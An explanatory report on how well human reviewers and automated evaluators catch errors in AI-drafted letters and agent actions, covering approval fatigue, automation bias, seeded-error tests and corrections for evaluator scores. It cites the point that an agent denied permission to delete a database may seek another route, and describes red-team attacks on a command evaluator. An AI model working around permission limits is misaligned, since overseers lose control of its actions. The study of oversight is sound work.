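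Reviewers also need the authority to reject drafts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites the researcher Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system without meaningful control over it. A handler is in that position if rejecting a draft requires a manager's permission and counts against a daily target. The insurer should let handlers reject a draft with one click and give them the same credit for a rejection as for an approval.

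Some cases will be too hard for the first reviewer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that who should review which cases and how to resolve disagreements remain open questions. The insurer could send hard letters to a senior claims specialist, who would decide within one working day and record the reason. If 5% of flagged letters are hard, the specialist would review about 33 a month, which would take 11 hours at 20 minutes each. The software must hold each letter until the specialist answers, because releasing letters after a time limit would let some go out unread when the specialist is overloaded.

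Reviewers need a separate way to report faults they cannot fix themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that intervention can require changes to a model or to the data that feed it. If the fault is that the output uses last year's wording, the report should go to someone who can remove the old file from the document store.

### Can people still approve what agents do?

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argues that repeated approval does not work. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, he expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action in a long agent task "impossible by construction".

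*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, raises the related objection that meaningful oversight of general-purpose AI takes up the time, attention and expertise the technology was supposed to free. The objection is strong for analysis that a reviewer would have to redo in order to check, but weaker for a claim letter that takes ten minutes to write and three to check.

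Amazon instead keeps a person accountable for the whole workflow without asking anyone to approve every step. Each agent has its own identity, and the log records on whose behalf it acted. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and further limits depend on the agent and the task. Brandwine concedes that none of this is foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it, and knowing who deployed the agent does not undo the damage.

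Mitchell and colleagues agree that current oversight works badly, but they blame the way developers and deployers build and run agents. They argue that tests before launch cannot cover every sequence of actions, so people need to assess agents while the agents are running. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help overseers regain their understanding of what is happening. They want deployers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising their professional skills. Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on research on automation and human attention, so a deployer would still have to test them on its own agents.

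Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon began having senior engineers review AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. AWS guidance also recommends that a person approve agent-written code before it enters protected parts of a codebase.

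Brandwine objects to constant approval, and Amazon's own practice keeps approval for selected changes, so the two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. The insurer's refund agent shows the difference in workload. If each of its 2,000 monthly refunds takes eight tool calls, approving every call means 16,000 decisions, or 133 hours at 30 seconds each. If 100 refunds exceed £40, approving only those takes five hours at three minutes each, and three minutes is enough time to open the customer's file.

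Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop review as today's default, and many expected to move towards supervision as confidence grows. That confidence should come from measured error rates. Suppose the insurer's reviewers find no material error in 1,000 acknowledgement letters. If they catch 60% of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. That may be low enough to stop approving acknowledgements one by one, but this sample doesn't measure the error rate in refusals.

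## How many errors reviewers catch, and what raises the number

The estimates for the insurer's review queue were based on reviewers catching 60% of wrong letters. Researchers have measured actual catch rates by planting errors in work for people to check, and most of the rates they found were below 60%.

Reviewers miss some errors because of automation bias and others because of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests. A deployer needs to know which is the cause, because shorter shifts might reduce fatigue but would do little for a handler who trusts the assistant from the first letter.

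### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. In auto mode, an automated evaluator approves or blocks each command instead.

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The evaluator blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

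Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the evaluator's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The rejection rate suggests that they look harder at plans, which come up less often and involve bigger decisions, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

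Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and a programmer might read more carefully when a command could delete the company's database. An evaluator that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how often its evaluator blocked safe commands in the experiment.

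Anthropic also looked at real sessions. Among those its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The experiment also gives some evidence that human and automated checks tend to miss the same errors. The testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the evaluator blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it let through (5%). Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

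### Errors in work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that reviewers have to look for, unlike a dangerous command, which is visible in the prompt. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the defect made the checks fail, and in the last two the code was correct.

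Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers to tick a box confirming that they are sure would therefore add little.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again. But they tested a risk related to the task's requirements in only 40 attempts, and the test produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant. For example, one agent-written billing function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

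The handler who approved the burst pipe letter made the same kind of mistake when she checked the clause against last year's policy.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference overstates how much slower reading helps. The average catch rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved one defect 8% of the time and another 75%.

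Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits. Five of the 20 physicians noticed that one draft attributed a child's diabetic emergency to a stomach bug. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

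This was a small simulation with only four errors, and its error rate of 22% was far above the insurer's 2%. Reviewers who see errors less often may become even less watchful, so claims handlers could catch a smaller share of errors than the physicians did.

### How wrong advice changes a judgment

In these studies, people approved or edited finished work. Other researchers have tested whether wrong advice harms decisions that people make themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

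Physicians offered correct AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% in each group did, NEJM Clinician reports.

One objection is that wrong advice from any source would have this effect. A physician who trusts a respected colleague's mistaken opinion may also misdiagnose the patient. The trial had no group that received the same wrong advice from a person, so it cannot rule this out. It also had no group without advice, so it does not show whether faulty AI left physicians worse off than no AI at all.

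*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Incorrect human advice might have the same effect, but a deployer can act without settling that question. If people tend to accept any confident draft, a deployer who replaced the assistant with a junior employee would still need someone to check the policy separately.

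Experienced reviewers are less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but they still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment did not involve generative AI, but it shows how quickly a run of good suggestions can lead people to accept a bad one.

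Physicians may copy AI output less in real consultations than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the AI's assessments, although the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the physicians. The trial does not give a catch rate, because the researchers planted no errors.

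### Where review removed most of the errors

Human review cut the share of medical notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026). The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018).

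Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcription from the audio and compared it with the note at every stage.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
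|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. O'Kane and colleagues do not mention the transcriptionists, so a reader could easily credit the whole improvement to the physicians.

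Even so, both groups did better than the reviewers in most of the experiments above. Transcriptionists edit text for a living, and the physicians already knew what they had meant to say. Many of the software's errors were also obvious nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" in place of an instruction to follow up in three to five days. A language model's errors are more often fluent sentences or omissions, and O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

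The dictation study is therefore good evidence that review can work when reviewers have the source and a clear task, but it is much weaker evidence of how many errors a busy handler will find in a fluent refusal letter.

### Warning cues and better displays

A warning beside a doubtful recommendation can improve decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 72 physicians trained in AI into two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each case. Each rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families.

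The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. Because the physicians received all the cues together, the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light's reliability also depends on the models behind it and the documents supplied to them.

A display that organises the evidence can help reviewers work faster without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked which requirements the agent had met, and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight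 answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the rest.

With the new display, correct judgments rose from 35 of 48 (72.9%) to 37 of 48 (77.1%), too small a difference to mean much. Going by the published averages, participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. People who recognised a wrong answer did so about 41 seconds faster with the new display.

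The new display also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that the researchers based the marks on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick.

Explanations can also lead reviewers to miss errors. In an earlier round of the same research, several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. For the insurer's handlers, reading the assistant's explanation of a refusal would be a poor substitute for checking the current policy.

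### Training, feedback and deciding first

In the first Qazi trial, wrong AI recommendations lowered physicians' scores even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour general AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

Knowledge of the work itself seems to help reviewers more than experience with AI does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the radiologists showed a similar pattern. An insurer with a limited training budget would probably gain more from teaching reviewers how policies change from year to year than how language models work.

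Feedback may also help. Participants in the Python study saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the second round, in which they resolved nearly twice as many silent defects. Their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, as there was no comparison group without feedback. One participant also suspected "a trap in the questions", which people would seldom suspect in ordinary work.

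A visible mistake seems to make reviewers more careful only briefly. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a task with failing checks, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, emailing handlers after a bad incident would do little to help them catch errors in the letters they read the following week.

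A popular proposal is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot anchor them. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians who used a specially prompted version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

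It remains unclear whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice helps people catch errors, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors. The AI alone also scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it usually worked. Deciding first gave physicians more chance to disregard the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. A deployer would need to test both orders on cases where the AI is wrong.

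Deciding first caused a practical problem in the trial. The physicians entered their own answers into the system before it gave its analysis, and the AI's answer, which was meant to be independent, tended to follow theirs. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the insurer asks handlers to decide whether a claim is covered before they see the draft, it should keep their answers out of the assistant's prompt. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the draft was meant to save, so the insurer might limit it to large refusals.

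### Rotation and automated checks

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, though no experiment described here compared rotated reviewers with others. If the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers reflects fatigue, replacing a reviewer before the fiftieth prompt should help. But a new reviewer who has to learn the background of each case may miss errors that an experienced one would find. Rotation would also do little against automation bias, because the replacement may trust the assistant just as much.

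The insurer can easily find out whether it needs rotation by comparing catch rates at the start and end of a shift. If the rates are the same, there is no decline for rotation to correct.

Automated checks have produced the largest measured gains, at least for dangerous commands. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its evaluator with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the evaluator, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. The drop shows that engineers can improve an evaluator by studying what it missed, and then use the improved version on every later case.

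A software rule that checks the policy date in claim letters works as well on the ten-thousandth letter as on the first, but it cannot judge whether a water leak was sudden or gradual. If software checks the dates, handlers can spend their three minutes judging the leak.

### Testing the insurer's own reviewers

Published catch rates range from 13.6% to more than 90%, depending on the reviewers, the errors and the source material. A deployer therefore needs to measure its own rate, which it can do by planting known errors in the review queue.

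The fictional insurer prepares 100 wrong letters, based on mistakes it has found before, and mixes them into a month's 10,000 drafts. The software gives each one a mark that handlers cannot see, and blocks it from reaching a customer even if a handler approves it. The insurer has told staff that it runs these tests, but not when. Handlers stop 40 of the 100.

The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* trials is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.049. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range of 30.4% to 49.6%. The Wilson interval, which is slightly more accurate for small samples, gives about 31% to 50%. The assumed 60% is well outside both ranges. If the seeded errors resemble the real ones, handlers who read every letter stop about 80 of the month's 200 wrong letters (plausibly 62 to 100), instead of 120.

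Results for each type of error are more useful than the total:

| Seeded error (invented) | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 17 of 25 | 68% | 48–83% |
| Wrong clause number | 12 of 25 | 48% | 30–67% |
| Missing appeals deadline | 7 of 25 | 28% | 14–48% |
| Last year's policy | 4 of 25 | 16% | 6–35% |

The overall catch rate of 40% applies only if real errors have the same mix as the seeded ones. If half of the real errors involved an old policy, a fifth involved clauses, a fifth deadlines and a tenth amounts, the rate would be 30%. The table also supports spending money on a date rule and an automatic search for the appeals deadline, because these would cover the two types of error that handlers miss most often.

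The insurer should not use the test to rank handlers. If ten people each received ten seeded letters, someone who caught four would have a confidence interval of 17% to 69% for their catch rate, which would overlap with almost everyone else's. One small test also can't show whether a remedy works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, the insurer would need about 390 seeded letters before the change and another 390 after it.

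An organisation that tests handlers with seeded errors also needs to count the correct letters they wrongly reject, because a handler who rejected every letter would catch all 100 errors without distinguishing good letters from bad. Seeding too many errors can also distort the result, because people check more carefully when errors are common. Adding 100 wrong letters to a month's work raises the share of wrong letters from 2% to about 3%, but adding them all to one day's work would raise it to nearly 20%.

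A seeded test covers only errors that somebody thought of. The insurer can partly correct for this by adding each newly discovered real error to the next test. It should also show handlers the seeded letters they missed, because the Python study suggests that such feedback may improve later checks.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Low catch rates raise the question of whether laws and policies should rely on human review at all. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He argues that research suggests people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty and controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

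The second flaw is more serious. An agency that would never let an unreliable program decide who receives benefits may adopt it if an official signs each decision. If the official usually agrees with the program, the signature does little except make the agency more willing to use it. Green calls this a false sense of security and says it lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability.

Imperfect review still prevents harm. At a 40% catch rate, the insurer's handlers stop 80 wrong letters a month. This does not refute Green's argument, because he does not claim that reviewers catch nothing. The insurer still has to decide whether it would launch an assistant that sends 120 wrong letters in every 10,000 after review. If it would not, adding the words "reviewed by a person" to the procedure should not change that decision.

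A second reply is that the AI should be compared with the process it replaces. Handlers who write letters from scratch also cite the wrong policy sometimes, and Green himself accepts evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately than public servants. If the old process produced 150 wrong letters in 10,000, the assistant would be an improvement even with its weak review. The insurer can know this only if it measured the old error rate before launch.

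Green would keep human oversight and allow algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. A private insurer has no equivalent public review, but it can adopt the first step by running a seeded-error test before it relies on handlers as a safeguard.

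### Who takes the blame for a missed error

Review also creates a person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this person after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, although the blamed operator protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe where the accident began, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

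Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. Deployers who worry that excusing reviewers will make them careless can still hold them responsible for what they were able to check, without holding them responsible for what the system didn't show them.

Seeded-error results help to show when a reviewer is to blame for a missed error. If handlers miss 84% of letters based on last year's policy, the handler who approved the burst pipe letter performed like most of her colleagues. Disciplining her would leave the next handler with the same screen and the same old file. The manager who saw the 84% figure and changed nothing had more control over the outcome than she did. A handler who approved 50 letters in a minute without opening any of them would be more to blame,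 and the review times in the log would show it.

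## Measuring error rates and reporting them on a risk dashboard

A seeded test measures what share of wrong letters the handlers stop. The insurer also needs to measure how many wrong letters the assistant writes before it can put a meaningful error rate on a dashboard.

### Starting with a random sample

The most dependable method is to pick letters at random and have someone check each one thoroughly. Suppose software picks 300 of the month's 10,000 drafts, leaving out the seeded ones, and the checkers find a material error in six. The estimated error rate is 6/300, or 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. Between about 90 and 430 of the month's drafts could therefore plausibly contain a material error.

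The width of that range depends mainly on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of letters. A sample of 300 from 100,000 letters would be almost as precise. Halving the width requires sampling about four times as many letters.

The insurer should decide whether to sample drafts or posted letters. Sampling drafts from the trace log shows how well the assistant works, while sampling posted letters shows what customers receive. At a 40% catch rate, about 1.2% of posted letters would be wrong. The dashboard label should specify which error rate is being reported, or it will mislead some readers.

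Checkers miss errors too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a company's AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and had two people independently label the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, and 8 of these were the same. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. If the insurer's checkers miss a quarter of errors, a measured error rate of 2% means a true rate of about 2.7%. Checkers therefore need more time than a handler gets, and they need the current policy open beside the letter. Checking 300 letters at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Adding a few letters with deliberate errors to the checkers' pile would show how many they miss.

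### Why complaints and flagged letters cannot replace the sample

The number of complaints depends on how likely affected customers are to complain, as well as on how many letters are wrong. If the insurer adds a complaint link to its letters and the share of affected customers who complain rises from 5% to 10%, complaints double even though the share of letters with errors hasn't changed. Customers like the one with the burst pipe never appear in the complaint count.

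Flagged letters are a selected group, so neither their error rate nor that of the unflagged letters is a good estimate of the overall rate. In the review queue described earlier, the automated evaluator flagged 650 letters, of which 160 (25%) were wrong. The error rate was 0.4% among the rest and 2% overall.

The drafts that staff use are also an unrepresentative sample. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker for replies to patients. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts that staff used and 0.69 in those they did not. An organisation that checked only the drafts its staff used would underestimate the assistant's overall error rate.

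Even a large sample can be unrepresentative if people choose what goes into it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used AI to draft notes from recorded visits. The physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 notes and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would be 3.4% to 8.2%. That interval allows only for chance, and not for bias arising because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot, assessed notes from their own visits, and mostly returned fewer assessments than the organisers asked for.

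### Sampling rare, serious cases more heavily

A simple random sample contains few rare cases. If 500 of the insurer's 10,000 letters refuse claims of more than £1,000, a sample of 300 would include about 15 of them, too few to learn much from about the errors that cost customers most.

The insurer could instead sample 150 of the large refusals and 150 of the other 9,500 letters. If checkers find nine errors among the refusals and three among the rest, the rates are 6% and 2%. The overall rate must weight each group by its share of all letters:

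0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.2%

Adding up the errors without weights would give 12 in 300, or 4%, nearly twice the correct rate. The heavier sampling gives the insurer a usable range for large refusals (3% to 11%), but it widens the margin on the overall rate from about 1.7 percentage points either side to 2.1.

This approach suits any small group that is easy to identify in advance and where errors would have serious consequences. If a group has only 30 or 40 letters a month, the insurer may as well check them all.

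### Correcting an automated evaluator's score

An evaluator can score all 10,000 letters overnight, so it is tempting to put the share it flags straight on the dashboard. That share mixes real errors with false alarms. Two properties of the evaluator determine the mixture:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong letters that it flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of good letters that it leaves unflagged.

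The flagged letters consist of the wrong letters it catches and the good letters it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' output. The insurer's evaluator has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 6.5% of letters. The corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%. The uncorrected figure is more than three times the corrected rate.

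The insurer learns the sensitivity and specificity by running the evaluator on letters that people have already checked, known as a calibration set. Those two estimates are uncertain as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. They write it for the share of correct answers, but it works equally well for wrong ones:

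variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the flagged rate among *n* letters, *r* is the corrected rate, *c* is the specificity measured on *m*₀ good letters, and *s* is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ wrong ones.

If the insurer calibrates on 200 good letters and 100 wrong ones, the standard error is about two percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 6%. That interval is wider than the one from the plain random sample, for which people also checked 300 letters. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Because 98% of letters are good, a small error in measuring how often the evaluator flags good letters shifts the estimated error rate a lot. The insurer would need to calibrate on about 1,500 good letters to match the precision of the random sample. Lee and colleagues recommend a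 small pilot first, to find out which kind of letter most needs checking.

The evaluator is much better at showing change. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the flagged rate would rise from 6.5% to 8%. With 10,000 letters a month, that rise is about four times the standard error of the difference between two months, which chance alone would rarely produce. The insurer can use the random sample to estimate the error rate and the evaluator to track changes in it, as long as the evaluator stays the same and can detect the new type of error.

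### When the correction breaks down

Suppose a provider's update lowers the evaluator's specificity from 95% to 93%. The flagged rate rises to about 8.5%, and the formula, still using the old specificity, puts the estimated true error rate at 4.6%. The dashboard would show that errors had more than doubled, even though the letters had not changed. The insurer should therefore rerun the calibration set after every change to the evaluator's model or prompt.

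The formula can also produce a negative number if the evaluator flags fewer letters than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a program that judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The program wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the paper set the estimate to zero whenever the program marked a smaller share of pairs as similar. Such a zero should carry a note on a dashboard, because it means the evaluator can't distinguish the true rate from zero.

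A weak evaluator makes the divisor small, which magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the divisor for a language model that graded biology answers by two other models. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies errors elevenfold. When Fiedler used a single calibration for both models, the corrected comparison ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. If the insurer replaces the model that drafts its letters, it should recalibrate the evaluator before comparing the old drafts with the new.

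A formula cannot correct for an evaluator that flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent with an automated check that could fail a conversation. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check failed none, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

The check missed faults mostly because it was not connected to the scores of a language model that was writing notes about suspected bugs. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes for 125, and 114 of these described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the model recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". A better category would not have changed the check's results, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The miss rate may not transfer to other systems, since the test conversations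 came from a program that produced more hard cases than real customers would. The same missing connection could exist in any system, however, and a deployer can look for it by feeding in an obviously wrong letter and seeing whether anything happens.

### How well evaluators agree with people

An evaluator's rate of agreement with people is nearly useless as a measure of quality when errors are rare, though suppliers often quote it. A program that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect checker on 98% of the insurer's letters, while the real evaluator, which catches 160 of the 200 wrong ones, agrees on only 94.7%.

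Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The program that never flags anything scores 0, and the insurer's evaluator scores 0.36.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, had two people independently accept or reject 60 answers from an unreleased marketing assistant. They agreed on 83.3% of the answers, but two people who accept most answers will often agree by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.36. A language model acting as evaluator agreed with one person 80% of the time (kappa 0.44) and with the other 73.3% (kappa 0.15). An evaluator can hardly match human judgment when the humans disagree, so the insurer should first write a definition of material error that two checkers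 apply in the same way.

Much larger studies confirm that percentage agreement overstates reliability. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On a widely used test of which of two answers people prefer, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. On a harder test with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 for the weakest model to 0.88 for the strongest, so reliability depends heavily on the choice of model.

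A consistent evaluator can still be inaccurate. In the same study, one small model gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. An evaluator that grades one letter at a time can't favour a position, but it could overlook a missing deadline just as consistently.

Some studies found much closer agreement between evaluators and people. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity rules, compared two evaluators with the majority verdict of three people on about 1,000 responses. Both evaluators matched the majority about 91% of the time (kappa about 0.86), but less often when the request hid its purpose. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a smaller study, the evaluator agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9%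 of the time.

Both studies gave people and evaluators the same written rules for yes-or-no questions, which probably helped. The insurer would likely get more reliable scores from asking "Does the letter give the appeals deadline?" than from asking "Is this a good letter?" It should also measure sensitivity separately for each type of error, as it does for handlers' catch rates.

### Indicators and what a good value can hide

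The table shows eight indicators from the insurer's dashboard. Each could look good for a bad reason.

| Indicator | Calculation | Invented value | What a good value can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material error rate | Wrong drafts ÷ drafts in the random sample | 2% (0.9–4.3%) | A small group with a much higher rate |
| Seeded-error catch rate | Seeded errors stopped ÷ seeded errors | 40% | Types of error that nobody has seeded |
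| Override rate | Drafts rejected or materially corrected ÷ drafts reviewed | 1% | Handlers who approve without reading |
| Edit rate | Words changed ÷ words in the final letter | 9% | Rewording that leaves the error in place |
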